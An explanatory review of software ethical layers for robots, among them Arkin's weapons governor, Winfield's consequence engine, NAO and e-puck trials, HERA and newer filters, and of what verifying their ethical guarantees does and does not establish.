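# Software frameworks for ethically constrained robot behaviour and the verification of their guarantees

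## What would it mean to guarantee that a robot behaves ethically?

Machine ethics is the branch of computer science that studies how computers can take right and wrong into account when they choose what to do. Since the late 2000s, researchers have built robot software with an *ethical layer*, a component separate from the robot's ordinary controller that uses ethical rules to block, rank or propose actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys the early examples. Researchers generally credit the first to Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which designed a component to veto unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons. Later systems were built for tasks such as steering a robot into the path of a person walking towards danger, or deciding when a robot should remind a patient to take medication.

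Many developers of these systems report having verified them, and some speak of guarantees. The scope of these claims depends on what the developers proved, about which part of the robot, and under which conditions.

### Where an ethical layer sits

Most robot controllers fit a model with three levels. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, illustrate it with a delivery robot. The top level sets a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level turns the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns each task into motor actions like raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist joint. Some simple robots have only the bottom level.

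An ethical layer adds a fourth part to this hierarchy and can examine proposals at any level. It might predict what would happen if the robot delivered the package, the door opened, or the arm made a certain movement. Goals and tasks have no physical consequences until the controller turns them into movements, so a layer that judges them by their outcomes needs its own model of the controller to predict those movements. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put their layer between tasks and motor actions because their rules about keeping people from harm fit that level best. Their layer receives the tasks the controller suggests and passes on the most ethically suitable one for execution. An *ethical governor* is a layer that only permits or suppresses what the controller has already proposed, while a *consequence engine*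 simulates the outcome of each possible action before the robot chooses one.

Vanderelst and Winfield give practical reasons for putting the ethical checks in a separate layer. They accept that engineers could instead spread the checks through the whole controller, and they suspect that animal brains work that way. But engineers can move a separate layer from one robot to another, change its rules for different users, and use it as a last check before the robot moves. The layer can also keep a record for accident investigators. Most important for verification, engineers can analyse the layer without analysing the rest of the robot, which may contain far more software than anyone could check exhaustively. However, a proof about the layer does not cover the rest of the robot.

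### Ethical by design, or reasoning about ethics

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorts machines into four classes. *Ethical impact agents* are machines whose operation has any ethical consequences; a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. Aircraft collision warnings are one example. Cash machines are another, because they treat customers honestly by paying out the right amount, though no part of their software represents honesty. *Explicit ethical agents* hold general principles and apply them to varied situations, so they act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". *Full ethical agents* also have consciousness, intentionality and free will; Moor's main example is normal adult humans.

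A care robot whose motors cut out when its bumper touches something is ethical by design. If the same robot stores a rule about respecting a refusal of help, and consults that rule before it telephones anyone, it reasons explicitly about right and wrong. The subject here is explicit ethical reasoning. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, explain that such reasoning is useful in changeable surroundings because designers cannot work out in advance the ethics of every action the robot could take. Unlike a full ethical agent, an explicit one cannot decide its own criteria for right and wrong. Whoever develops or deploys it must therefore ensure that its reasoning is sound, which is why verification is of interest.

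The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents is disputed. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, count a vehicle with Arkin's governor as implicit, because the governor removes unethical actions from the available options. For them, an agent is explicit only if a theory of what counts as ethical partly predicts its behaviour and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. In their example, a robotic floor cleaner works near stairs. If its makers can prove that it will never push a toddler down them, the cleaner is implicitly ethical, however clever it is otherwise. By this definition, an explicitly ethical robot could not be guaranteed to behave ethically. At most, someone could verify that it always takes certain considerations into account.

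That definition suits their interest in legal liability, since a product that breaks a firm guarantee is defective, while a machine that exercised judgement and chose badly raises a different question. Moor's distinction is more useful for asking what engineers have proved, because it depends on how the software works, and the proofs are about the explicit rules inside the software.

### Verification, validation and the tools for them

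*Verification* means showing that a system meets its stated specification. If the specification for a care robot requires a call for help within four minutes of a fall, verifying the robot means showing that its program makes the call in time. *Validation* means showing that the specification is the one people wanted. For the care robot, this includes checking whether four minutes is the right limit and whether the resident wants the robot to call anyone.

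*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a validation of a care robot's rules. Researchers asked academic experts whether the rules were clear, complete, correct and in line with the values at stake, and whether any were missing. One expert suggested giving the user more autonomy by refining the rule on how the robot opens a training session. Verification would not have produced that suggestion, since a program can follow the original rule perfectly.

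Verification comes in several forms. The most familiar is *testing*, in which engineers run the system on chosen cases and compare the result with an *expected answer*, the output they have decided to count as correct. For example, they might lay a dummy on the kitchen floor and time the robot's call. Whoever supplies the expected answer decides what the test can reveal. The results are also limited to the chosen cases, so ten successful trials in a kitchen don't establish how the robot would respond to a fall on the stairs.

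*Model checking* uses a tool to automatically explore every reachable state of a finite model or program, rather than selected cases, and check whether a property always holds. Suppose a care robot's decision program receives three yes-or-no inputs: whether a person is on the floor, whether the person responds, and whether the person agrees to a call. There are eight possible combinations at any moment, and the tool follows every sequence of them that could put the program into a new state. Because the number of states is finite, the search can in principle finish, either showing that the property holds or producing a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that leads to a violation. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, distinguish checking a model of a program from checking the program itself. Checking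 the program itself is usually much slower, but it removes the risk that the model differs from the code.

Properties for a model checker need an exact language, and *temporal logic* supplies one. Its operator □ means "always", at every moment from now on, and ◇ means "eventually", at some moment. The care robot's duty might read:

□(fallen → ◇call)

A temporal logic formula can require that whenever a person has fallen, the robot eventually calls for help. This requirement is weaker than it looks, because a call made a week later satisfies it. A rule with a four-minute deadline needs a logic or a model that includes a clock.

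Several of the ethical layers that researchers have verified are *BDI agents*, programs that make decisions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Here, a belief is stored information, which may be false; a desire is a long-term goal; and an intention is a goal that the program is actively pursuing. A care robot might have the belief that a person is on the floor and the desire that the resident be safe, and from these form the intention to call for help. Because the program stores these items in readable form, engineers can inspect both a decision and the reasons for it.

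Properties can also be stated about the robot's beliefs, and Dennis and colleagues base their whole method on this. The obvious safety property is □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens, but checking it requires a model of the entire world around the robot. They replace it with □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes that", and gloss this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Read strictly, the formula requires more than the gloss, because the agent must always believe that nothing bad happens. A robot with no belief either way satisfies the gloss but not the formula. Both versions concern only the program's internal states, which a model checker can search. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting guarantees cover the system's decisions but not its external effects.

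### Four claims about one fallen person

"The robot's ethical behaviour has been verified" can mean at least four things, and one example shows how they differ. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) discuss a prototype home robot for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. They write its duties as *SLEEC rules*, which have the form "when trigger then response, unless condition" and encode a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm. The "unless" clause is called a *defeater*. Under one rule, when a person is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Under another, when the smoke alarm sounds, it must call emergency support within two minutes.

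*Rule consistency* is the claim that the rules can all be obeyed together and do not defeat the robot's purpose. These two rules fail both conditions. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The fire rule requires a call within the next two minutes, but the fall rule forbids one for all of that time. (The rule sets the ban at four minutes and the paper's discussion says three, but the rules conflict either way.) The fall rule also defeats the robot's purpose, because an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot may not call when the person most needs it to. Calinescu and colleagues fix both problems by cutting the ban to one minute and applying it only when the person is responsive. The robot must then also be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

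Even if the rules are in order, the program may break them. *Decision correctness* is the claim that, given its inputs, the decision program always chooses as the rules require. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design whose engineers had inadvertently let the robot put its current task ahead of an emergency. A checking tool found a case in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to obtain assent and call, a total of five minutes when the rule allows four. The repaired fall rule keeps the four-minute limit, so this design would break it too.

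Even if engineers correct the design and a model checker finds no further violation, *behavioural compliance*, the claim that the physical robot with its real sensors and motors acts as the rules require, can still fail. If the vision software classifies a person lying under a blanket as laundry, the program never receives the belief that someone is on the floor, and it correctly acts as if nobody has fallen. Or the program may issue the command to call for help when the wireless network is down. Bremner and colleagues accept that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on verifying such machines, describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Some of the arm's requirements seemed satisfied in simulation,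 but trials on a physical testbed then exposed what the equipment could not do.

The remaining claim is *ethical adequacy*, that the rules are the right ones for the people and the setting. For example, the ban on calling after a refusal now lasts one minute, a figure Calinescu and colleagues chose as one way to allow the fire call. The consistency check does not establish whether one minute is an appropriate length of time to honour a conscious adult's refusal. After that minute, the repaired rule neither forbids nor requires a call. A resident who values privacy might object to this, and so might a daughter who worries that her father's "no" reflects his impairment more than his wishes. Their disagreement would remain even if the robot always followed the rule.

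Dennis and Fisher make the same distinction about their own research. They had checked a robot's decision program against Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, a convenient ethical code for testing. In their 2024 paper, they state that this verified that the program followed the laws but did not validate whether the laws matched the values of the people concerned.

### What engineers mean by a guarantee

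In everyday speech a guarantee is a promise about what will happen. In engineering it is a property that holds under listed assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe this as a basic pattern of specification: the system assumes that certain things are true and, in return, guarantees that certain others will be. For the fallen person, writing "B fallen" for the program's belief that someone has fallen, the reasoning can run as follows:

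- Proved of the program: □(B fallen → ◇call)
- Assumed of the sensors: □(fallen → ◇B fallen)
- Assumed of the telephone and network: □(call → ◇alerted)
- Therefore: □(fallen → ◇alerted)

The conclusion that emergency staff eventually learn of every fall follows logically, but the model checker established only the line about the program. Getting from decision correctness to behavioural compliance also requires the two assumptions, which need separate evidence, such as trials of the camera or records of network failures. If the camera misses a fall, the proof remains valid but does not apply. The derivation does not address ethical adequacy, because someone chose the property before the proof began.

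Dennis and colleagues designed their method to keep such assumptions visible. They argue that when a single large model covers both the robot and its surroundings, users and even the modellers may not notice the assumptions in it. They therefore check the decision program against every combination of inputs it could receive, whatever the world is like, and state hypotheses about the world separately afterwards. A reader who doubts a hypothesis can then see which conclusions depend on it.

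A system's *operational design domain* is the full set of conditions under which it should work. Farrell and colleagues observe that many autonomous systems now in use are reliable only within such limits. They consider this often sensible, because the limits make a system feasible to deploy and certify. The care robot's domain might include a single resident, a flat on one floor, adequate light and a working network. If a visitor falls in the dark during a power cut, the guarantee doesn't apply, so it isn't broken even if no help comes.

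## How does a separate ethical layer block or choose a robot's actions?

Every ethical layer gathers evidence about what an action would do and applies rules to that evidence. Designs differ in where the evidence comes from and in whether the layer can only refuse actions or can also propose them. Later work builds on two early designs, Arkin's ethical governor of 2009 and Alan Winfield's consequence engine of 2014.

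### Permission to fire

Arkin's group designed its governor for armed robots and built a prototype in a simulator, where it controlled an unmanned aircraft carrying missiles and bombs. The governor sits between the controller and the hardware that releases the weapons. When the controller issues an attack command, the governor intercepts it and works through four steps.

One of the governor's programs first turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into logical statements that serve as evidence, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It repeats this for each new proposal.

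Then the governor applies its prohibitions. Each one is a logical formula, stored with a plain-language explanation for the operator. One prohibition, which comes from the laws of war, forbids an attack whenever this formula is true:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means the system has identified the target. If the formula of any active prohibition is true, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the responsible rule to the planning software.

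The governor holds fire by default. It permits an attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation applies, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".

The last step assesses proportionality, the requirement that harm to civilians should not be excessive relative to the military gain. Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor searches for release positions that would destroy the target. It discards any that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimate of deaths and damage. A table sets the acceptable level of collateral damage for each level of military necessity, from 1 to 5. For example, only low collateral damage is acceptable at level 2, while even high damage is acceptable at level 5. If the best position would cause too much damage, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon meets the limit, it suppresses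 the attack. In this step, the governor can therefore change the weapon and the release position as well as permit or refuse the attack.

The developers described two simulated missions in which they set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate. In one mission, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the kill zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The obligation to engage convoys applied, and the search found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, so the governor permitted the strike even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

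These missions are evidence of decision correctness in two cases, since the program applied its rules as written to the facts it received. They are not evidence about perception, because the developers assumed accurate target recognition was achievable and supplied the necessary information in each scenario, as Dennis and Fisher point out. The taxi raises a question of ethical adequacy, since whether one possible death there counts as "low" damage depends on numbers that the developers called hypothetical.

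In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said that the prototype was a proof of concept that nobody intended to field, and that it covered only the laws relevant to narrow operations because capturing all the laws of war was impossible. The wider architecture includes what Arkin calls an ethical adaptor, modelled loosely on guilt, to compensate for bad damage estimates. When a strike does more damage than the software predicted, the adaptor makes the robot less likely to release that weapon in similar circumstances, and after enough such errors the robot stops attacking altogether. This is only a partial remedy, because the adaptor can't act until the first unexpected harm has happened.

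### The version for patients and caregivers

A veto cannot prevent harm that comes from doing nothing. Arkin's group met this problem when it moved the design into healthcare. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a robot for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease weakens control of the facial muscles, so caregivers miss the expressions they would normally respond to, and the relationship can deteriorate.

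The software monitors the two people instead of checking a controller's proposals. It turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements and uses rules to select a spoken remark or a gesture. These rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. Arkin told Weng that the robot should step in when, for example, the two people start yelling at each other or one starts to leave the room. Despite its name, this system is not a governor in the sense used here, because it starts actions of its own.

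Gathering evidence is also much harder than in the military version. A map can show where a cemetery is, but not whether a patient feels humiliated. Arkin called recognising a loss of dignity "the hard part". His group modelled emotions such as the caregiver's empathy and the patient's shame, and tried to keep each within acceptable bounds.

For the evaluation, the researchers recorded the robot intervening in simulated situations. Shim reports in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that they showed the videos to people aged 60 or older, asked whether the robot's responses were appropriate, and used the answers to improve the rules. Such evidence about ethical adequacy is rare in this field, although the viewers were judging other people's staged quarrels. In February 2017 Arkin said that tests with people aged 50 or older were under way and that the group had not yet worked with patients.

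### Simulating every action first

Arkin's aircraft received its facts from the scenario, whereas the robot in Winfield, Blum and Liu's *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) produces its own evidence by predicting what its actions would do. The small wheeled robot has a simulator of itself and its surroundings, including anything else that is moving. Its consequence engine simulates each possible action in turn and scores the outcome for everyone involved. It passes the results to the controller only after trying all the actions.

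In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. An outcome scores 0 if it is safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
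| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it outputs the action that is least unsafe for the human.

Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the second part of the rule applies, and the robot chooses "ahead right", which has the lowest human score. It drives into the person's path, even though this action scores 4 for the robot and two others score 0. If the person had been walking somewhere else, all four human scores would have been equal, and the robot would have stood still or gone left.

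The robot's own score has no influence when the human scores differ. As written, the rule would send the robot into the hole to improve the human's score from 10 to 9. The scores also contain ethical judgements. Scoring a collision as 4 treats it as a minor harm, which is doubtful if the person is frail.

### The e-puck trials

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, simple robots small enough to run on a tabletop. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It could avoid obstacles but drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations.

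Computing time limited how many actions the engine could consider. The engine ran every half second, and the simulator worked at about 600 times real speed, so each run could simulate about 300 seconds. Each action was simulated 10 seconds ahead, which allowed about 30 actions per run. The researchers therefore gave the robot a grid of 30 points to choose from as destinations.

They also replaced the scores in the table with a continuous calculation. One function favoured points near the robot's goal. A stronger one favoured points near the other robot, but was active only when the simulation predicted danger for that robot. The robots' program therefore differed from the printed rule, and a proof about the rule would not automatically cover the program. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had to write a new version of the engine before they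 could model-check it.

When a single robot stood in for a human, the ethical robot rescued it every time. The ethical robot left its route and moved into the other robot's path, triggering collision avoidance that turned the other robot away from the hole. The rescue relied on this reaction, so a person who stepped round the ethical robot and kept walking might still have fallen in.

The researchers then added a second stand-in human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times (9%) and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2014) explains that the robot clearly had time to rescue one, but sometimes failed because it dithered. It started towards one stand-in, turned towards the other, and arrived too late for both.

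The robot dithered because the engine made a fresh choice every half second and the controller kept no record of the previous one, so a small change in position could reverse the decision. Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between two people, partly because he thought ethicists should write it and partly because he wanted a balanced dilemma. Even a coin toss would probably have saved more of the stand-ins, provided the robot stuck to the result. The engine also compared only single actions. It never simulated stopping one stand-in and then going after the other, so the three double rescues came from luck in the robots' timing and positions.

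### A humanoid robot with fewer options

Vanderelst and Winfield applied the idea to NAO robots, walking humanoids about knee-high. Instead of a grid, their layer evaluated at most five destinations: two marked locations and three points along the human's predicted path. A second NAO played the human, and the layer predicted that this robot would walk in a straight line to whichever marked location it was facing.

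For each option, the layer predicted where the robot and the human would end up, and scored each of them by the final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous location:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot itself and 0.92 half a metre away. If the human had given no order and was not in danger, the layer added the two scores. Otherwise it used only the human's score. When the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2, the layer sent the robot to the best one.

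The human counted as out of danger when the score exceeded 0.75, which the formula puts at a boundary of about 36 centimetres for d. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the formula's constants arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results. Arbitrary constants may be harmless in their small arena, but someone would have to justify the 36-centimetre boundary near a real machine.

In four experiments the robot behaved as Asimov's laws require. It avoided danger when left to itself, walked into danger when ordered to, put itself at risk to stop the human, and postponed an order while it did so. It obeyed the order to walk into danger even though the layer gave obedience no value. The order removed the robot's own safety from the total, and since the human was standing still, every option then had the same score. The layer therefore did not intervene, and the robot carried on to the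 dangerous spot.

Adding a second human again caused a problem. The two humans walked towards different dangerous locations, and the layer added up their scores. Vanderelst and Winfield thought a reasonable robot would first stop the person closest to danger and then try to stop the other. Their robot went to the slower person, who was further from danger, because the layer maximised the predicted result of a single action. They had not foreseen this, and they present it as a reason to verify such software.

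Verification would have caught the problem only if the specification had included a rule for who should come first, and deciding that is a matter for validation. The program did maximise the sum of the scores, so it would have passed a check against "always choose the action with the highest sum".

Dennis and Fisher note that simulation suits physical safety but is not effective for establishing risks to someone's autonomy, and is unlikely to be enough for privacy within a family or a group of health workers. As a partial answer, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that predictions can also come from stored information. A robot that reminds a patient to take medicine could look up the expected benefit of a dose, or the harm of missing it, in figures from a health worker, and keep reminding the patient only while those figures were above a threshold. This makes the problem manageable, but the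 quality of the robot's decisions then depends on the figures and on whoever set the threshold.

### A layer that proposes its own actions

The e-puck controller had to offer every point on the grid because the engine could choose only from what it received. This doesn't scale to robots with many possible actions, and changing the controller to suit the ethical layer gives up part of the benefit of keeping them separate. Bremner and colleagues therefore let the layer generate extra options itself, and only when it needs them. About once a second, their system goes through these steps:

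1. The controller suggests tasks, in this case walking to object A or to object B.
2. A simulation module predicts the result of each task. It reports how close the human and the robot would come to danger, and how close the robot would get to its objective.
3. If every suggested task would leave the human too near danger, the decision module, which is a BDI agent, calls a planner module.
4. The planner adds three tasks. One is to walk to the earliest point on the human's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, and the others are to walk to two points further along.
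5. The simulation module tests the new tasks as well, and the decision module picks the best of the whole set.

The decision module compares tasks two at a time, applying Asimov's laws in order, instead of adding the measurements into one total. It first compares how safe the tasks are for the human. If they tie, it compares how well they carry out a human's order, and if they tie again, how safe they are for the robot. Two extra rules settle any remaining ties. If the human is far from danger, the module chooses the task that gives the robot more waiting time at the meeting point. If the human is close to danger, it chooses the task with the shorter walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

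Thresholds decide what counts as a tie. Let d(t) be the predicted distance between the human and the danger if the robot carries out task t, and let θ be the threshold. Task t₁ beats task t₂ on human safety when

d(t₂) < θ and d(t₁) > d(t₂)

(This follows the paper's verbal explanation, but the printed formula reverses the comparison.) Suppose θ is 1.5 metres. A task that leaves the human 1.6 metres from danger beats one that leaves the human at 1.4 metres, and no lower-priority consideration can change that. But tasks that leave the human at 1.6 and 3 metres tie, even though the difference is larger, so an order to the robot could decide between them.

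Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's ethical behaviour depends on its thresholds as well as its rules, and that a high threshold for danger to the robot would make it more inclined to protect itself. They argue that clear labels at least let people inspect these numbers. The layer also logs its reasoning so people can examine it later.

### Five experiments with two NAO robots

In the trials, one NAO robot ran the ethical layer and another acted as the human. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres, with a dangerous object A and a safe object B on the far side. Four tracking cameras supplied all positions. In the first four experiments, the thresholds for danger to the human and to the robot were both 1.5 metres.

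| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its own goal is A; human stands still | Went to B instead |
| Obedience | Human orders it to A | Went to A |
| Save human | Human walks towards A; robot's goal is B | Blocked the human, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | Human walks towards A and has ordered the robot there | Blocked the human, then went to A |
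| Extra rules | As "save human", with the tie-breaking rules switched on | Waited on the human's path, nearer to A, then went to B |

The robot made the choice the laws require in all five experiments. However, the paper reports one trial of each, which the researchers describe as representative of several, and gives no success rate. A single representative run could not have revealed the dithering seen across the 33 e-puck runs.

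In the "save human" trial, the robot's walking times differed from the simulator's predictions, so it reached the human from the side instead of head-on. Frequent replanning made up for the error, but the stand-in human moved at only about 2 centimetres per second, so the layer could correct its plan around 50 times while the human covered a metre. A person walking normally would cover that metre in about the time the layer takes to make one decision.

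The test of the layer's model of people was even easier. The model assumes that a human walks in a straight line to an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. In the trials, a robot programmed to behave this way stood in for the human, so they could not show what would happen with someone who turned round, hurried past, or knew about the danger and had a reason to approach it. The trials therefore support behavioural compliance only for people who behave as the model assumes. Bremner and colleagues say that the planner's method of choosing meeting points also does not generalise well and that other settings would need a better one.

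In the fifth experiment, the researchers reduced both danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that the extra rules would work properly in the small arena. In the earlier "save human" trial, both acceptable meeting points were within the robot's own danger threshold, so the robot chose between them based on its own safety and took the one further from A. With the lower threshold, both points counted as safe for the robot. The tasks therefore tied, and the robot applied the waiting-time rule and chose the point closer to A, which let the human walk nearer to danger.

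### Letting a neural network judge the task

In the designs so far, people wrote all the rules and scores by hand. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, March 2026) describes a governor for robot arms that replaces part of this with machine learning. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The governor has the same place in the system as Arkin's.

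The learned part is DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers trained it on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a written description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The explicit part is a formula and a threshold:

R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − the larger of p and 1 − p) + 0.2 × the variance of p and 1 − p

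If the risk R is below the threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position. The researchers intended the second term to account for the model's uncertainty and the third for the spread of its probabilities.

Because the formula has only two categories, safe and unsafe, all three of its terms depend on p alone, and R rises whenever p rises. Comparing R with a threshold is therefore equivalent to comparing p with some other threshold. The explicit part of this governor amounts to a cut-off on the network's output. It has no separate rule, such as Arkin's ban on attacks near hospitals, that could overrule a confident mistake by the network.

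The network makes many mistakes, with an accuracy of about 73%. It correctly classified 1,173 acceptable cases and 866 unsafe ones, but it raised 324 false alarms and missed 419 unsafe cases, roughly a third of the unsafe total. Its error on validation examples also rose during training, from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75, which the researchers recognise as a sign that it was memorising its training data. The governor has more misses than false alarms, although the researchers describe it as a conservative safety filter, which would normally have fewer.

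The tests used simulated task descriptions, and the researchers leave trials on real arms to future work. They also say that the governor assesses the intention behind a task and complements ordinary safety sensors. This limit matters because the description "move the box to the shelf" sounds equally harmless whether or not somebody's hand is in the way. Unlike Arkin's governor, the design can accept tasks that nobody listed in advance, but it is hard even to define a correct decision for it, because no written rule specifies which descriptions the network should classify as unsafe. Researchers can only measure its error rate.

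### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) keep the rules explicit but make the response gradual. They criticise governors and consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans, because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome. The dithering e-puck is a good example of this problem.

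Their filter takes the controller's proposed action and looks for a nearby action that breaks the rules less. Each rule becomes a function that is negative when the robot breaks the rule, and more negative the worse the violation. The filter chooses the action u that minimises

(distance from u to the proposed action)² + η × (weighted sum of violations)

where η sets how strongly the filter enforces the rules. They prove that the violation term is zero exactly when the robot meets every rule, and that under mild conditions a best action always exists.

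Neither result guarantees that the chosen action obeys the rules. Suppose a controller proposes a speed one unit over the limit, and the rule has a weight of 1. If x is the remaining excess, the filter minimises (x − 1)² + ηx. With η = 1, the minimum is at x = 0.5, so the robot still exceeds the limit by half a unit. The excess disappears only when η is 2 or more. Arkin's prohibitions were absolute, but this filter only penalises breaking a rule, and the engineer decides how heavy the penalty is by setting η.

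In the main test, four simulated agents crossed a shared space over 200 episodes. With no filter, agents were too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Rules about each agent's own behaviour reduced this only to 17.9%. Adding rules about the distance between pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1%, and then adding a rule against deadlock reduced it to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4% to 91.5%.

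Almost all of the improvement came from adding the distance between agents to the rules. Governors were originally criticised for not judging longer sequences of actions. The filter in this test still corrected one step at a time, so the result provides little evidence about the benefit of judging longer sequences. Batzorig and colleagues leave trials on physical robots and a direct comparison with ethical governors to future work.

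## How are ethical theories turned into programs?

Arkin's and Winfield's groups wrote rules for particular tasks, such as releasing a weapon or keeping someone out of a hole. Other researchers start from a general theory of right and wrong and try to make a program apply it to any situation they describe to it. The description must include what causes what, and the researchers must turn the theory into a test that each possible action passes or fails. They also have to pick a theory. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that no ethical theory is widely accepted and that existing systems tend to be tied to one standpoint or family of standpoints.

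### A lie as a causal model

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that applies several theories to the same description of a situation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, give the example of a care robot that is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. The robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, but it works. A programmer describes the case to HERA in five parts:

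- **Actions:** the robot lies or refrains.
- **Consequences:** Mr Smith has a false belief, feels motivated, exercises and is healthy. Each is either true or false.
- **Mechanisms:** one rule for each consequence gives its causes. The lie produces the false belief, which produces the motivation, then the exercise, then the health. Loops are not allowed.
- **Utilities:** numbers give the value of outcomes, here −1 for the false belief, +5 for health and −5 for ill health.
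- **Intentions:** the robot lies in order to make Mr Smith healthy.

Later versions add background facts, such as whether it is dark.

HERA uses a *but-for test* to identify causes: x caused y if both happened and y would not have happened but for x. To check this, the program sets x to false, ignores the mechanism that normally determines x, and recalculates everything that depends on x. Without the false belief, Mr Smith would not be motivated, would not exercise and would not be healthy, so the belief is a cause of his health.

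The utilitarian test adds up the utilities of each option and permits only the options with the highest total. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores −5, so the test permits only lying. The *doctrine of double effect*, from Catholic theology, allows a harm as a side effect of doing good but never as the means to it. It forbids the lie in the same model with the same utilities, because the robot uses the false belief to get Mr Smith exercising.

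Lindner and colleagues consider such disagreement useful because a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a person. HERA also reports which condition an action breaks, and their prototype robot, IMMANUEL, turns this into a spoken explanation.

The but-for test can give odd results. In another of their examples, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard. Double effect permits this because the crew's action does not cause the death under the but-for test. If the crew did nothing, the boat would sink and the victim would drown anyway.

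HERA can handle some uncertainty about values. In one toy example, a robot does not know whether baking a cake is good or whether killing three people is good. It starts with four equally likely models and updates their probabilities when it sees people praise or punish something. After one person praises a cake and another punishes a killing, its utilitarian test gives an 80% probability that baking is permissible and a 20% probability that killing is. The causal mechanisms, which a person has to build, stay fixed. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that the agent cannot revise them when its surroundings change. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), a framework for judging lies and truthful statements, similarly treats the causal rules as certain, although the speaker may be uncertain about the facts.

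### Changing the model with the context

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) rebuilt HERA inside a BDI agent called Juno. In each cycle, Juno updates its beliefs from its sensors, adjusts the ethical model to the current context, tests the available actions and carries out one that passes, or does nothing if none passes. The adjustments let one system use different values at different times. In a smart home, for example, being able to see has a value of 10 by default but 0 at night, when waking the residents has a negative value.

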